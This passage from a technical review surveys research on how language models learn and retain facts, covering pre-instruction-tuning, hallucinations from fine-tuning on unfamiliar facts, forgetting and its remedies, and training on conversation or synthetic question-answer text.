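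Pre-instruction-tuning also helped when the practice material covered other topics and the test was still on films, as it should if practice teaches a general way of reading. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 36.9 per cent, against 23.6 for the usual order, and the 70-billion-parameter model scored 55.2, against 42.8. A model that had practised on Wikipedia articles and then trained on the invented biographies answered 58.1 per cent of questions about them, compared with 29.6 per cent for one trained on the biographies alone. Jiang and colleagues also collected 93 questions that Google users had asked about the test films. Pre-instruction-tuning got 27 of them right and the usual order 20, a difference too small to establish much.

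### Attempts by other groups

Saito and colleagues say in a footnote that they could not reproduce Jiang's results, "probably because of hyper-parameters", which are settings such as the learning rate and the number of passes. That explanation is plausible, since one pass and three passes gave very different scores in the original experiment, but it also means the method needs careful tuning.

Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2024) did reproduce a gain in *Self-Tuning*, though it was uneven. They used Wikipedia pages created in September and October 2023, most of them too recent for Llama 2 to have seen, and a collection of news articles.

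| Model and new documents | Usual order | Pre-instruction-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, biographies | 5.1% | 11.6% |
| Llama 2 7B, many topics | 5.7% | 8.7% |
| Llama 2 7B, news articles | 13.4% | 19.0% |
| Llama 2 7B, films after practice on biographies | 3.8% | 4.5% |
| Mistral 7B, biographies | 13.9% | 23.1% |
| Qwen2 7B, biographies | 9.4% | 9.5% |

The scores are low partly because the models trained on the new documents only three times and partly because the marking was harsh. Llama 2 scored 31.8 per cent on the biographies even when given the right page. The usual-order model also finished with a perplexity of 6.8 on the biographies, against 2.1 after pre-instruction-tuning, so it had either learned the pages less thoroughly or lost more of them during the question stage. This comparison therefore doesn't isolate extraction as well as Jiang's.

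The likely reason for the film result is that practice on biographies alone is too narrow. Jiang's models practised on a range of topics before moving to films, and they kept most of their advantage. The absence of any gain for Qwen2 is harder to explain.

Zhang and colleagues then added other tasks to the practice questions, which a program generated from the practice articles. The model had to give each article a title, fill in missing names, complete sentences, judge whether a statement followed from the text, and write out the article from its title. It then read the new biographies as plain text, as before, and correctly answered 23.7 per cent of the questions about them, about twice as many as with ordinary pre-instruction-tuning. Mixing some practice questions in with the biographies raised that to 31.5 per cent.

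This supports the idea that earlier practice affects how much a model learns from later documents, since the new biographies were identical in both cases. It also suggests that questions are less special than they seemed, because many of the added tasks don't resemble anything a user would ask.

### Auxiliary views

Tutorials, blog posts and forum threads often explain famous research papers. Lee, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?*, call such texts auxiliary views and tested what they contribute. They took 36 documents absent from the training data of OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3: twelve computer science papers, twelve medical case reports and twelve opinions from American appeal courts. A language model rewrote each document as blog posts, textbook chapters, and questions with long answers in the style of the website Stack Exchange.

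In the version closest to ordinary pretraining, Lee and colleagues resumed training the 7-billion-parameter model from an intermediate point and added this material for 100 steps. Every condition had the same number of tokens about the documents.

| Added text | Multiple-choice questions on stated facts | Multiple-choice questions requiring inference |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.3% | 41.3% |
| Original documents, repeated | 37.2% | 42.1% |
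| Originals and nine paraphrases | 37.5% | 41.7% |
| Originals, paraphrases and auxiliary views | 40.3% | 49.2% |
| Auxiliary views only | 42.3% | 50.9% |

The model did best on facts from a document when it had read explanations of the document (auxiliary views) but not the document itself. For factual questions, the exact target phrase appeared in the explanations 33 per cent of the time and in the originals 70 per cent of the time, so the explanations didn't help simply by containing the answers more often. However, when the model had to complete a statement instead of choosing an answer, it gave the correct phrase a lower probability after training on explanations alone than after training on the originals. The benefits of explanations were also slight in a model with 1 billion weights and grew with model size.

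The table also shows that the remedy from the biography experiments doesn't always work, since nine paraphrases added almost nothing here. In other runs, Lee and colleagues found that paraphrasing helped when each training step processed a small batch of text, as in the biography experiments, and that the benefit shrank as batches grew. They suggest that large batches include enough unrelated text to stop the model from overfitting to one wording, as paraphrases also do.

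The question format had no clear advantage for teaching facts. Training on question-and-answer texts gave a score of 39.8 per cent on the factual test, compared with 39.4 for textbook chapters and 38.8 for blog posts. This does not contradict Jiang and colleagues, who tested documents for which the model had seen no questions. But a developer who already has the new documents can rewrite them directly, and much of the later work uses this approach. *SPA* (2026), for example, compares several methods of generating training text from the source documents, including plain rephrasing and question-answer pairs.

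Lee and colleagues also tested order by generating textbook chapters and placing them at the start, middle or end of training. The chapters covered the background a reader would need for each document but left out the document's own new ideas. If preparation of any kind made later reading more effective, the chapters should help most at the start. On the factual questions, the gains over the original model were 2.2 points with the chapters at the start, 2.6 in the middle and 2.5 at the end. On the inference questions, the gains were 6.8, 5.3 and 5.3, and the start's 1.5-point lead amounts to about five questions out of 322. On both measures based on the probability of the correct phrase, the start was slightly worse than the other positions.

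The study does not support the mechanism that Jiang and colleagues propose, but it does not test it directly either. Background chapters give a model concepts, but they don't show it which clue it will later have to work from, as practice questions do. The run also lasted only 100 steps, which left little time for an early chapter to change how the model processed later text. The result does count against the broader claim that a model, like a student, should always learn the basics before the advanced material.

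## New facts taught in the conversation stage

Jiang and colleagues taught Llama 2 new facts through articles, but developers can also put new facts directly into the question-answer pairs they use for fine-tuning. They often do so by accident, because the answers, written by people or other models, contain facts that were missing from the model's earlier training data. By 2023, several researchers had conjectured that this trains a model to hallucinate, meaning to give plausible but false answers. A model rewarded for stating facts it never learned may come to answer every question, whether or not it has the relevant knowledge.

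### Four degrees of knowledge

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested the conjecture on PaLM 2-S, a base model from Google. They used simple questions from the EntityQuestions dataset, such as "Who founded Science of Mind?" They asked the model each question ten times, each time after a different set of four examples, and recorded its most probable answer and 16 randomly sampled ones, for a total of 170 answers per question. They used these answers to sort the facts into four categories by how well the model already knew them. They then fine-tuned the model on one category at a time and tested it on a mixture of other facts.

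| Category of training fact | Model's answers before fine-tuning | Share of questions | Test accuracy at the best point in training | Test accuracy after 50 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | Most probable answer always correct | 24% | 40.5% | 40.0% |
| Maybe known | Most probable answer sometimes correct | 23% | 43.6% | 43.2% |
| Weakly known | Only sampled answers sometimes correct | 17% | 39.2% | 35.4% |
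| Unknown | Never correct | 36% | 37.5% | 25.8% |

Long training on unknown facts mostly harmed the model's recall of facts it had known well. Accuracy on highly known test facts fell from 95.6 per cent at the best point in training to 55.8 per cent after 50 passes through the data.

In mixed training sets, the model learned the unknown examples much more slowly than the known ones. Test accuracy peaked after 5 to 10 passes, when the model had learned most of the known examples and few of the unknown. Removing the unknown examples made almost no difference at that point. They did harm only later, as the model learned them, and a regression across all the mixtures fits the pattern well:

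$$\text{accuracy} \approx 36.9 + 7.3\,K - 8.3\,U$$

Here *K* and *U* are the known and unknown examples the model has learned, each as a fraction of the training set. Learning every unknown example in a half-unknown set should therefore lower accuracy by about 4 points. In practice, accuracy fell from a peak of 43.0 per cent to 38.8 per cent.

The damage also extended to kinds of question absent from fine-tuning, though the coefficient for unknown examples was smaller there, at −3.0. For example, learning where an unfamiliar place was could make a model worse at saying who founded a company. Gekhman and colleagues took this as a sign that the model had learned to answer without knowledge. They also concluded that fine-tuning does more than the superficial alignment hypothesis allows. Accuracy on other "maybe known" facts was 69.9 per cent after training on facts of that kind, compared with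 60.1 per cent after training on highly known ones, so the choice of examples affects how well a model uses what it has read.

When "I don't know" replaced the answers to unknown questions, accuracy on the questions the model answered no longer fell with longer training and stayed at 61.8 per cent. But at its best point the model answered only 58.7 per cent of the questions, so it got about 36 per cent of the whole test right, compared with 43 per cent for the model that always answered.

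### Obscure facts and attention to names

Facts that are little known but not new can also cause this problem. In *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction*, Ghosal, Hashimoto and Raghunathan (2024) fine-tuned two base models of 7 billion weights, Llama 2 and Mistral, on correct answers about well-known or lesser-known subjects. Models trained on the better-known half of the facts outscored those trained on the lesser-known half by 7 points on history questions from MMLU, 6 on PopQA and 4 on EntityQuestions. They also matched or beat models trained on the full set.

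Their explanation concerns attention, the part of a transformer that determines how much each earlier token contributes to the next prediction. Suppose the question is "What is Edwin Wallock's occupation?" The name can lead the model to a stored fact, while the word "occupation" leads only to common occupations, of which "actor" is a decent guess. In a one-layer transformer, Ghosal and colleagues proved that each training example changes the attention in proportion to

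$$s_{\text{rel}} - p_{\text{rel}}$$

where the two terms measure how much the subject's name and the rest of the question help to produce the correct answer. If the model has only a weak link from Wallock to his job, the difference is negative, and training moves attention from the name to the question. Since other questions about occupations use the same words, the model then gives less weight to everyone's name. The facts are still in its weights, but the weaker ones lose out to the generic guess.

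To test this in Llama, Ghosal and colleagues made two training sets in which every answer was "USA", "soccer" or "actor", one about famous subjects and one about obscure ones. The test questions had other answers, so repeating those three would not help. The model trained on famous subjects scored 44.5 per cent, compared with 37.4 for the model trained on obscure ones, and it also gave more attention to the subjects' names. The two models scored about the same on the most popular fifth of the test subjects but differed on less popular ones, as expected if weakly stored facts are the easiest to suppress.

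### Confident errors from reading alone

A model can hallucinate without any conversation training. Zucchet and colleagues observed this in small models trained only on invented biographies. During the plateau described earlier, whose length is almost proportional to the number of people, the models were not yet overconfident about people absent from the training data. Once they started to learn facts about individuals, they also started to give confident wrong answers about these unfamiliar people. They were less confident about them than about people in the training data, so their confidence still gave some indication that an answer was a guess.

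Zucchet and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on biographies of new people. Within a few hundred steps, performance on the original people collapsed, although the models had learned very little about the new ones. The damage was worse when there were more new people. Attention patterns hardly changed, and a toy network without attention reproduced the main results. Zucchet and colleagues therefore attribute the forgetting to changes in the feed-forward layers, which process each position in the text separately and appear to hold most of the stored associations.

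This seems to conflict with Ghosal's account, but the training texts differed. The new biographies followed the same pattern as the old ones, whereas Ghosal's models were learning to answer questions, so their attention patterns may still have been adjusting to that format.

### Guessing or overwriting

A model could lose accuracy because it has learned to guess instead of using the facts stored in its weights, or because learning new facts has changed those weights. Gekhman's experiments don show which explanation is right. For example, relabelling unknown questions with "I don't know" removes both the guessing and the new facts that could overwrite old ones.

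*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) repeated the 2024 experiment on newer models, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1. In the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, accuracy on well-known facts outside the training set peaked at 93 per cent, then fell by about 15 points as the model learned 8,000 unknown facts. When the model trained only on known facts, accuracy stayed near 96 per cent.

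To separate the explanations, they taught the model the countries of invented places. Some had city-like names, such as "Bergadena", and others had random codes, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model learned both sets completely. Learning a million city-like names lowered its accuracy on real facts by 39 points, while learning codes never lowered it by more than 4, regardless of how many there were. Names that mixed the two styles caused intermediate drops, which were larger when the model's activations for those names before fine-tuning were more similar to its activations for real cities.

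A general habit of guessing should have done equal harm in both cases, and so should a shortage of storage space. Kaplan and colleagues instead argue that similar names share storage. In their simplified model, learning that new subject *j* has answer $a_j$ changes the score of any answer *y* for an old subject *h* by

$$\eta\,\langle u_y,\; u_{a_j} - \bar{u}_j\rangle\,\langle k_j, k_h\rangle$$

where η is the learning rate, *k* is the internal representation of a subject, *u* is the direction that raises an answer's probability, and $\bar{u}_j$ is the average of those directions under the model's current prediction. The last factor measures the overlap between the two subjects. Bergadena overlaps strongly with Milan, so learning that Bergadena is in Greece also makes "Greece" a more likely answer for Milan.

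This is good evidence that the model did not learn to guess on every kind of question, but it could still have learned to guess on some. Codes are easy to tell apart from names, so a model could learn to guess about codes and still answer questions about cities as before. The experiment also measures only whether the model gives the right answer, so a wrong answer does not show that the fact is gone from the model's weights.

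*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (Dang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) suggests that the errors come from a habit, or at least from a failure to access what the model knows. The researchers first taught Qwen 2.5 the biographies of 2,000 invented people, then fine-tuned it on questions. When all the questions about one attribute, such as a person's university, concerned people the model had not read about, its accuracy on that attribute for familiar people fell by more than half. Its attention to the person's name also fell. Including some familiar people in the training questions for that attribute reduced the damage.

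The order of the questions also mattered. Dang and colleagues took a training set in which a fifth of the facts were known and moved those facts to the end. The model then answered almost as well as one trained entirely on known facts, and clearly better than one that saw the same questions in random order. This order also improved answers about attributes that the known facts didn't cover. None of these questions restated the facts used in the test, so the model must have retained those facts. In other experiments, the damage spread mainly to tasks with similar wording, even if they asked for something different, and much less to tasks that had the same meaning but different wording, as one would expect if the model had learned a response tied to particular phrases.

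*When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to reconcile these findings. The researchers fine-tuned the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 on documents about invented people and tracked its recall of facts it already knew. That recall collapsed, then partly recovered as the model learned the new facts, even though the old ones never reappeared in training. After the recovery, it slowly declined.

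The proposed explanation is that all the new answers initially push the model's representations in a common direction. The representations of old facts shift too, which makes the new answers too probable everywhere, but the model can still tell the old facts apart. Once the model has learned the new people individually, the common shift no longer helps, and training reverses it. Meanwhile, small changes specific to each fact accumulate and, unlike the common shift, erase knowledge.

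The old facts did not recover by themselves when the new facts concerned real products, whose names hint at the kind of company that made them. In that case the common shift remained useful. Palit and colleagues restored most of the old facts by removing the single strongest direction of change from each weight matrix, while removing a random direction of the same size had no effect. The edit also lowered recall of the new facts, but at the same accuracy on new facts, the edited model recalled more old ones, so the edit did more than undo the training.

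So the early loss is probably mostly a loss of access, with real overwriting building up as training continues. Dang's models usually trained for only three passes, which may be why known facts repaired them so easily. However, the evidence for this timeline in pretrained models comes from a single small one, and Palit and colleagues expect spontaneous recovery to be weaker on real data.

### Preserving old facts

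If the new facts are in the fine-tuning data only by accident, developers can stop training early or filter them out. According to Gekhman and colleagues, Meta aligned the fine-tuning examples for Llama 3 with what the model had learned in pretraining. Training only the attention layers also worked for Kaplan and colleagues, whose model learned the question format but only 1 per cent of the unknown facts, and kept 93 per cent accuracy on the old ones. This fits the idea that feed-forward layers store the facts. It also suggests that changes in attention alone don't do much harm, although half the training examples were well-known facts, which should protect attention to names according to Ghosal's theory.

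Kaplan and colleagues recommend self-distillation for developers who do want to add facts. They train the model on known facts for one pass, freeze a copy, and then penalise the model for departing from the copy's predictions as it learns the new facts. This cut the drop in accuracy on old facts from about 15 points to 2, with almost no effect on how well the model learned the new ones. The model forgot less when trained on Alpaca, an ordinary instruction dataset. Standard fine-tuning on Alpaca lowered accuracy on old facts by 7.4 points from its peak, or 2.6 from where the model started, and self-distillation reduced the fall from the peak to 1.7.

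Another remedy is replay, which mixes earlier training data with the new. In Zucchet's experiments it helped the model recover but didn't prevent the initial collapse. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) reports that replaying pretraining text greatly reduces forgetting, and that text generated by the model works equally well if the original data is unavailable. In experiments with invented people, *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models* (2026) found that even 10 per cent replay preserved much of the old knowledge. The same amount worked less well when it covered only half the people, so broad coverage seems to matter.

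### Preserving behaviour

Teaching facts through short answers can also change how a model converses. In *InstructReplay*, Shi, Kou and Zhou (2026) fine-tuned three small conversational models on 9,600 question-answer pairs drawn from technical documents or recent biomedical articles. One of them, SmolLM3-3B, became 21 percentage points more accurate on the new biomedical questions. However, its score on IFEval, a test of following instructions, fell from 71 to 9 per cent, and it wrote only one sentence when asked for a letter urging a friend to vote.

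Across the three models, scores on tests that require a written answer fell by an average of 35 points, while MMLU scores fell by 0.4. Shi and colleagues scored MMLU from the probabilities of the answer options, so the models didn't have to write anything. The typical response to an IFEval prompt shrank from 190 words to 20. Much of the apparent loss of ability therefore came from a change in how the models answered. But the steady MMLU score doesn't show that the models could still recall individual facts, because a model may pick a fact from four options without being able to supply it.

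Shi and colleagues tried several ways to keep the models close to their original behaviour while teaching them the new facts. The last column of the table gives the average decline on five general tests.

| Text used to preserve the original behaviour | Average decline |
|---|---|
| None | 28.1 points |
| The new questions and answers themselves | 20.6 points |
| Text the original model generated without a chat template | 9.2 points |
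| General instructions with the dataset's answers | 7.5 points |
| General instructions with the original model's own answers | 2.4 points |

The fourth method trained the model to imitate sampled words, while the last matched the original model's full probabilities, but this explains little of the difference in their results. Imitating the original model's words gave a decline of 3.1 points. With the best method, the models learned as many new facts as with ordinary fine-tuning. Anchoring the model on the new questions, much as Kaplan and colleagues had done to protect facts, preserved little of its general behaviour. A model that learns new facts from short answers also needs training on the longer conversations it should still be able to have.

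## Models trained on conversation or question-and-answer text from the start

Researchers had already trained the models in the last two sections on a vast body of documents before giving them new facts as questions. Some groups have skipped that stage and trained models from the start only on conversation or only on questions with answers. They can collect real conversations, which seldom cover encyclopaedic topics, or have a language model rewrite documents as questions and answers, which keeps much of the content but changes its form. A weakness that appears only with real conversations probably comes from their subject matter, while one that also appears with rewritten documents more likely comes from the format.

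### Real conversations

In 2020, Google trained Meena, a chatbot with 2.6 billion weights, only on conversation, using 40 billion words from public social media (Adiwardana et al., 2020). Google's later model LaMDA had up to 137 billion weights and learned from 1.56 trillion words, only about half of them dialogue (Thoppilan et al., 2022). The rest included Wikipedia, other web pages and text about programming. Thoppilan and colleagues write that this mixture let LaMDA serve as a general language model before any fine-tuning. But LaMDA was also far larger than Meena, so comparing the two doesn't show what the non-dialogue text added.

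A much smaller experiment does include a comparison. BabyLM is a yearly competition to train models on roughly as much language as a child encounters. For the 2025 round, Padovani, Bunzeck and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM*, trained a model of 135 million weights on 10 million words of talk between children and their carers. They split the transcripts into runs of three consecutive turns, kept a tag for each speaker, and named the model llamalogue. The comparison is with a baseline model that the competition's organisers trained on the full BabyLM collection, which is only about 30 per cent child-directed speech and also includes storybooks and Wikipedia.

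| Test | llamalogue | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar, broad vocabulary (BLiMP) | 56.1% | 72.2% |
| Grammar, words that children hear (Zorro) | 65.5% | 77.7% |
| Telling real words from invented ones | 40.3% | 57.2% |
| Basic knowledge of the world (EWoK) | 50.2% | 51.9% |
| Keeping track of objects as they move | 30.7% | 28.1% |
| Choosing a child's real reply | 64.3% | 58.1% |

Guessing would score 50 per cent on every test in the table except the one on tracking objects. In the last test, the model must give a child's real reply a higher probability than a random child's remark of the same length. Padovani and colleagues left out replies that repeat the parent's words, so a model can't succeed by matching words. Both options come from children, so familiarity with how children talk isn't enough either. The model must have learned something about which replies fit which remarks. Its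 6-point lead amounts to about 500 of the 8,000 test pairs.

Further training had mixed results. Padovani and colleagues used preference tuning on 18,000 pairs of real and random replies, much like the pairs in the test, and this raised the reply score to 68.4 per cent. When a larger Llama model wrote the good replies instead of children, the score rose only to 64.9 per cent. Reinforcement learning with four kinds of reward, such as a larger model's rating of each reply, lowered the score in every case, to between 60.6 and 63.7 per cent, and barely changed BLiMP results. The training was sometimes unstable, and Padovani and colleagues had not searched extensively for good settings, so these results are weak evidence against reinforcement learning in general.

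We can't attribute llamalogue's weak grammar to the conversational format, because the baseline differed in other ways too. The baseline was trained on more varied text, and probably about ten times as much of it, since the standard BabyLM collection has 100 million words. Neither model did much better than chance on basic world knowledge, so the experiment can't show whether conversation is a poor source of facts.

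### Equal amounts of conversation and other text

In *Is Child-Directed Speech Effective Training Data for Language Models?*, Feng, Goodman and Frank (2024) held the amount of training data constant by training the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 from scratch on five collections of about 29 million words each.

| Training text | Grammar (Zorro) | Word meanings |
|---|---|---|
| Real talk with children | 78.3% | 0.24 |
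| Synthetic conversations with children | 78.5% | 0.42 |
| Film and television subtitles | 81.0% | 0.38 |
| Wikipedia | 78.2% | 0.32 |
| BabyLM mixture | 82.9% | 0.42 |

The last column is the correlation between the model's and people's judgements of how similar two words are in meaning. The model trained on subtitles, which are nearly all dialogue, did better in both columns than the one trained on Wikipedia, so conversation as such did no harm here. The model trained on real conversations with children did worst on word meanings, well below the one trained on synthetic conversations with children.

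The difference must come from the content of the conversations. About 90 per cent of the real talk involves children aged 2 to 5, and the average utterance is four words long. The real transcripts also contain slips of the tongue and transcription errors. GPT-4 wrote the synthetic conversations for children aged 2, 5, 10 and 15, using prompts that varied the vocabulary, participants and type of conversation. The average synthetic utterance is 13 words long.

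Feng and colleagues repeated the comparison with RoBERTa, a model that learns by filling in blanks. The synthetic conversations gave a grammar score of 78.5 per cent, and no other collection gave more than 62.6. Wikipedia gave the best result on word meanings this time, and real talk with children again came last on both tests. The size of the grammar lead deserves some caution because RoBERTa processed the synthetic conversations one at a time and the other collections in blocks of fixed length.

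Sorting the real conversations by the age of the child made little difference. GPT-2 scored 75.6 per cent on grammar when the conversations ran from youngest to oldest, 77.6 when they ran from oldest to youngest, and 76.9 in random order. These gaps are only slightly larger than the variation between runs. Shuffling the turns within each conversation lowered the grammar score by about a point and also lowered the score on word meanings. Shuffling turns in the synthetic conversations, which have longer utterances, had almost no effect on the grammar score.

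*CLASS-IT* (Capone, Bondielli and Lenci, 2025) trained two models, with 100 and 140 million weights, on about 91 million words of mixed text before the dialogue stage, so it did not test dialogue-first training from scratch. The models then trained on telephone conversations and on questions and answers about Simple Wikipedia articles, either shuffled together or one set after the other. Averaged over all the tests, separate stages did slightly better than the mixture, and conversations followed by questions did slightly better than the reverse, but no schedule was consistently best. The question set had 8.7 million words and the conversations only 1.3 million, and Capone and colleagues suspect that this imbalance affected the comparison of orders.

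Training on chat alone can be enough when the task is narrow. In *Micro Language Models Enable Instant Responses*, Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) designed smartwatch models that write only the first four to eight words of a reply, while a large model in a data centre prepares the rest. They trained models of 8.8 to 29.5 million weights from scratch on 1.485 billion tokens of instruction dialogues, then fine-tuned them on another 323 million. GPT-4o rated openings from the larger of these models above those of some models with more than 100 million weights, but below those of the 135-million-weight SmolLM2. The data-centre model had to correct the opening in at most 8.4 per cent of cases.

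A reply can usually begin sensibly without stating a fact, so these ratings are weak evidence of what the model knows. The result does show that a very small model can learn to begin a reply from chat alone. The researchers had no version of the model trained on the same amount of document text, so the result doesn't show that chat is the best text to train it on.

### Documents with questions attached

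Naturally occurring question-answer pairs are scarce, but a language model can write more. In *Instruction Pre-Training*, Cheng, Gu and colleagues (2024) took 200 million web texts, about 100 billion tokens, and used a 7-billion-parameter model to write about five instructions with answers for one text in five, which added roughly 10 billion tokens. Each set of pairs followed its source document, and all the tokens counted towards the loss, so this is mixed training on both documents and question-answer pairs.

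With the same number of training tokens, training on pairs gave a modest benefit. A model with 500 million weights scored 54.8 per cent on a set of easy science questions, compared with 50.3 for one trained on documents alone. The two models were level on HellaSwag, which asks for the most likely continuation of a short description, and both scored about 25 per cent on MMLU, which is what guessing would give. The model trained on pairs scored higher on MMLU after both were instruction-tuned.

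The same group also trained an existing model, the 8-billion-weight Llama 3, on biomedical abstracts. Their results separate the effect of the documents from the effect of the questions.

| Further training | Average on five biomedical tests |
|---|---|
| None | 53.6% |
| General instructions only | 58.6% |
| General instructions and abstracts | 58.4% |
| General instructions and abstracts with questions attached | 61.3% |

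Adding the abstracts alone to the general instructions did not raise scores, but adding the abstracts with questions raised them by almost 3 points. Most of these tests supply the text the model has to classify or interpret, so the gain may not come from stored facts. Neither kind of training helped on questions from the American medical licensing examination, which come without a passage. Llama 3 scored 40.6 per cent before this training, 35.5 after training on the plain abstracts and 38.0 after training on the abstracts with questions.

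### From documents to instructions

Patel, Raffel and Callison-Burch (2026), in *FineInstructions*, replaced the documents altogether. Their method turns each document into several pairs of an instruction and an answer:

1. They collected about 21.5 million questions and requests that people had typed into chatbots, search engines and forums. They removed harmful requests and any that overlapped with common tests.
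2. A small model turned about 18 million of these into templates by replacing their specific details with descriptions. One template asks what effects "a medical or psychological condition" has. The model also described the kind of document that could supply an answer.
3. A second model compared these descriptions with each document, both as a whole and in five overlapping parts, and picked out six suitable templates. Looking at the parts separately ensured that the questions covered more than the opening.
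4. A third model, with 3 billion weights, filled in the blanks and composed the answers. At least 80 per cent of each answer had to come word for word from the document.
5. A judge model scored each pair from 1 to 5, and only pairs with a score of 4 or more stayed in the collection.
6. From the pairs for each document, a program picked as many at random as would fit within the document's own length in tokens. On average this left about three.

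The final step allows a token-for-token comparison. Patel and colleagues trained models with 1.8 billion weights on two collections of documents and on the instructions made from them. They trained for four passes over the smaller collection, which had about 23 billion tokens, and one pass over the larger, which had about 300 billion. From the larger collection, the method produced more than a billion pairs using 4.3 million different templates, none of which accounted for more than 0.09 per cent of the pairs.

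The rewriting only roughly preserves the content. In one example, a woman tells a diabetes mailing list that she won't be flossing five times a day, and imagines other members saying "Told you so" when she has lost all her teeth at 80. The method turned this into a question about the effects of diabetes and an answer about gum disease and tooth decay. It dropped her argument and joke, along with an advertisement and a request for donations. The instructions therefore differ from the documents in quality and subject matter as well as format, and part of any improvement may come from removing low-quality text.

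### Results by type of test

The main test, MixEval, combines questions from many older tests. Models write their answers, and a larger model marks each one against a reference answer.

| Test | Documents, 23 billion tokens | Instructions, 23 billion | Documents, 300 billion | Instructions, 300 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia without a passage (TriviaQA) | 3.2% | 13.2% | 20.4% | 20.9% |
| Exam questions with options (MMLU) | 30.1% | 47.0% | 28.0% | 45.2% |
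| Questions about a passage (DROP) | 5.2% | 33.2% | 13.6% | 38.0% |
| Everyday reasoning (CommonsenseQA) | 30.7% | 48.0% | 22.8% | 39.1% |
| Social situations (SIQA) | 33.3% | 38.7% | 41.9% | 31.2% |
| All of MixEval | 17.8% | 31.7% | 24.0% | 33.0% |

TriviaQA is the most direct test of stored facts because the model gets neither a passage nor a list of options. The instruction-trained model answered only about seven more of the 1,328 questions than the document-trained one with the larger collection, but four times as many with the smaller one. Rewriting may have helped the model store facts from a limited amount of text, or the document-trained model may not have learned how to answer questions.

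The large gains on DROP and MMLU probably come mostly from learning to answer. Patel and colleagues tested the document-trained models without first training them on conversation, so they compared a model that had practised answering from the first step with one that had never formally practised it. On MMLU, where guessing gives 25 per cent, the document-trained models scored 28 and 30 per cent. Patel and colleagues read some of the replies and found few that were badly malformed, but a model can write a well-formed reply without having learned to choose one of the options.

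Their results at other sizes also suggest that the scores don't mainly reflect stored facts. After training on the instructions, a model with only 300 million weights scored 31.9 per cent on MixEval, and a model six times as large scored 33.0. For document-trained models, the same increase in size raised the score from 18.5 to 24.0. If the 31.9 mainly reflected stored facts, the larger model should have scored much higher, because it can store more of them. MMLU scores were also slightly higher with the small collection than with the large one, which is hard to explain if they measure how much the models had learned about the world.

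A fairer test would give both kinds of model the same conversation training before testing them. The comparison does include three other ways of rewriting the larger collection, which reduces the advantage of practice. One keeps the documents and appends question-answer pairs. It scored 23.0 per cent on TriviaQA, the highest of any method, but only 33.5 on MMLU and 19.9 on DROP. Its questions often make sense only alongside the document, such as what club "Helen" likes. The FineInstructions questions can be understood without a document, as a user's would be, which may explain why they prepared models better for other tasks.

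The equal TriviaQA scores with 300 billion tokens are consistent with the biography experiments, in which several varied versions of the same text made facts easier to extract. These questions might have a similar effect because they name their subjects, but the three pairs per document usually cover different parts of it, so each fact still tends to appear in only one form.

Instruction training also improved open-ended replies. GPT-4 Turbo preferred the instruction-trained model's reply to the document-trained model's in 73.6 per cent of comparisons when the models were trained on the small collection, and in 63.6 per cent when they were trained on the large one. The advantage was smaller for models with 7 billion weights. GPT-4 Turbo preferred the instruction-trained model's reply in 59.0 per cent of comparisons, and on a second test of replies the document-trained model scored slightly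 higher, with 4.4 out of 10 against 4.3. Filtering by the judge model affected the style of the replies more than the test answers. With the large collection, filtering left the MixEval score almost unchanged, but GPT-4 Turbo preferred replies from the model trained on filtered pairs 61.4 per cent of the time.

Patel and colleagues didn't measure perplexity, and they concede that ordinarily pretrained models would probably do better on it. They also say their models give low probabilities to short answers because the models have learned to write long ones. Bits per byte would therefore underrate these models.

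### SYNTH and Baguettotron

The French company Pleias started from far fewer documents. It used about 58,700 Wikipedia articles to generate SYNTH, a collection that consists largely of questions with worked reasoning and answers. It then trained Baguettotron, a model with 321 million weights, on about 200 billion tokens of this material. According to Pleias, Baguettotron does better than most models of its size on general knowledge, mathematics and questions about supplied text. The other models were trained on different text, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of the question format.

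Two hundred billion tokens is about 3.4 million per article, counting any repeats. Even a long Wikipedia article has only a few tens of thousands of tokens. Nearly all of the wording, and presumably much of the reasoning, must therefore come from the models that generated SYNTH, and those models were first trained on a wide range of text.

FineInstructions depends less on the models that generate its data because it copies most of each answer, but Llama 3.3, with 70 billion weights, wrote the examples used to train smaller models to make the templates and answers. GPT-4 wrote Feng's synthetic conversations, which is one reason they were so varied. A model trained on such data can skip the reading stage because another model has already been through it. If nobody had first trained a model on documents, developers would have to use real conversations or pay people to write the questions.

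### Format or content

The poor grammar and vocabulary of models trained on talk with small children come mainly from the content of that talk. When trained on the same amount of text, GPT-2 did at least as well with subtitles and synthetic conversations as with Wikipedia. The models' lack of facts probably has the same cause, since parents rarely tell small children things like dates. A model trained on questions and answers derived from 300 billion tokens of web documents did about as well on trivia as one trained on the documents themselves. This evidence is indirect, because nobody in these experiments trained a large model on real conversations alone and compared its factual recall with a matched model's.

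The format itself does cause some weaknesses. A model trained only on instructions and long answers is likely to be worse at continuing an ordinary document, and it assigns too low a probability to a one-word answer even when that answer is right. Both are easy to mistake for missing knowledge. The format can also affect the content, because training text made from users' requests covers what users ask about. Mathematics accounts for 0.58 per cent of the FineInstructions pairs and code for 0.25 per cent, so the near-zero scores on mathematics tests are not evidence that the question format is unsuitable for teaching mathematics.

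### Learning to search from the first stage

A developer can also teach a single behaviour from the start and leave the rest of the reading stage as it is. Ponkshe, Je and colleagues (2026) did this with web search in *Search From the Start*. They inserted search queries, followed by their results, into ordinary documents at points where a search could help a model predict what came next. In a sentence about Dante, for example, a query might come just before his date of birth.

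The model GLM-5.2 marked suitable places for queries in 10,000 Wikipedia articles. It wrote each query using only the text before that place, so that the query would be less likely to give away the answer. Ponkshe and colleagues used these examples to train Gemma 4 E4B to annotate the full collection. They then ran the queries against an index of 134 million web pages and discarded results that had too little in common with the document's next few words.

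The training loss includes the document text and the queries but masks the search results, like the user's words in a conversation. If a result contains Dante's date of birth, the model can get the date right by copying it, so training does less to make the model memorise it.

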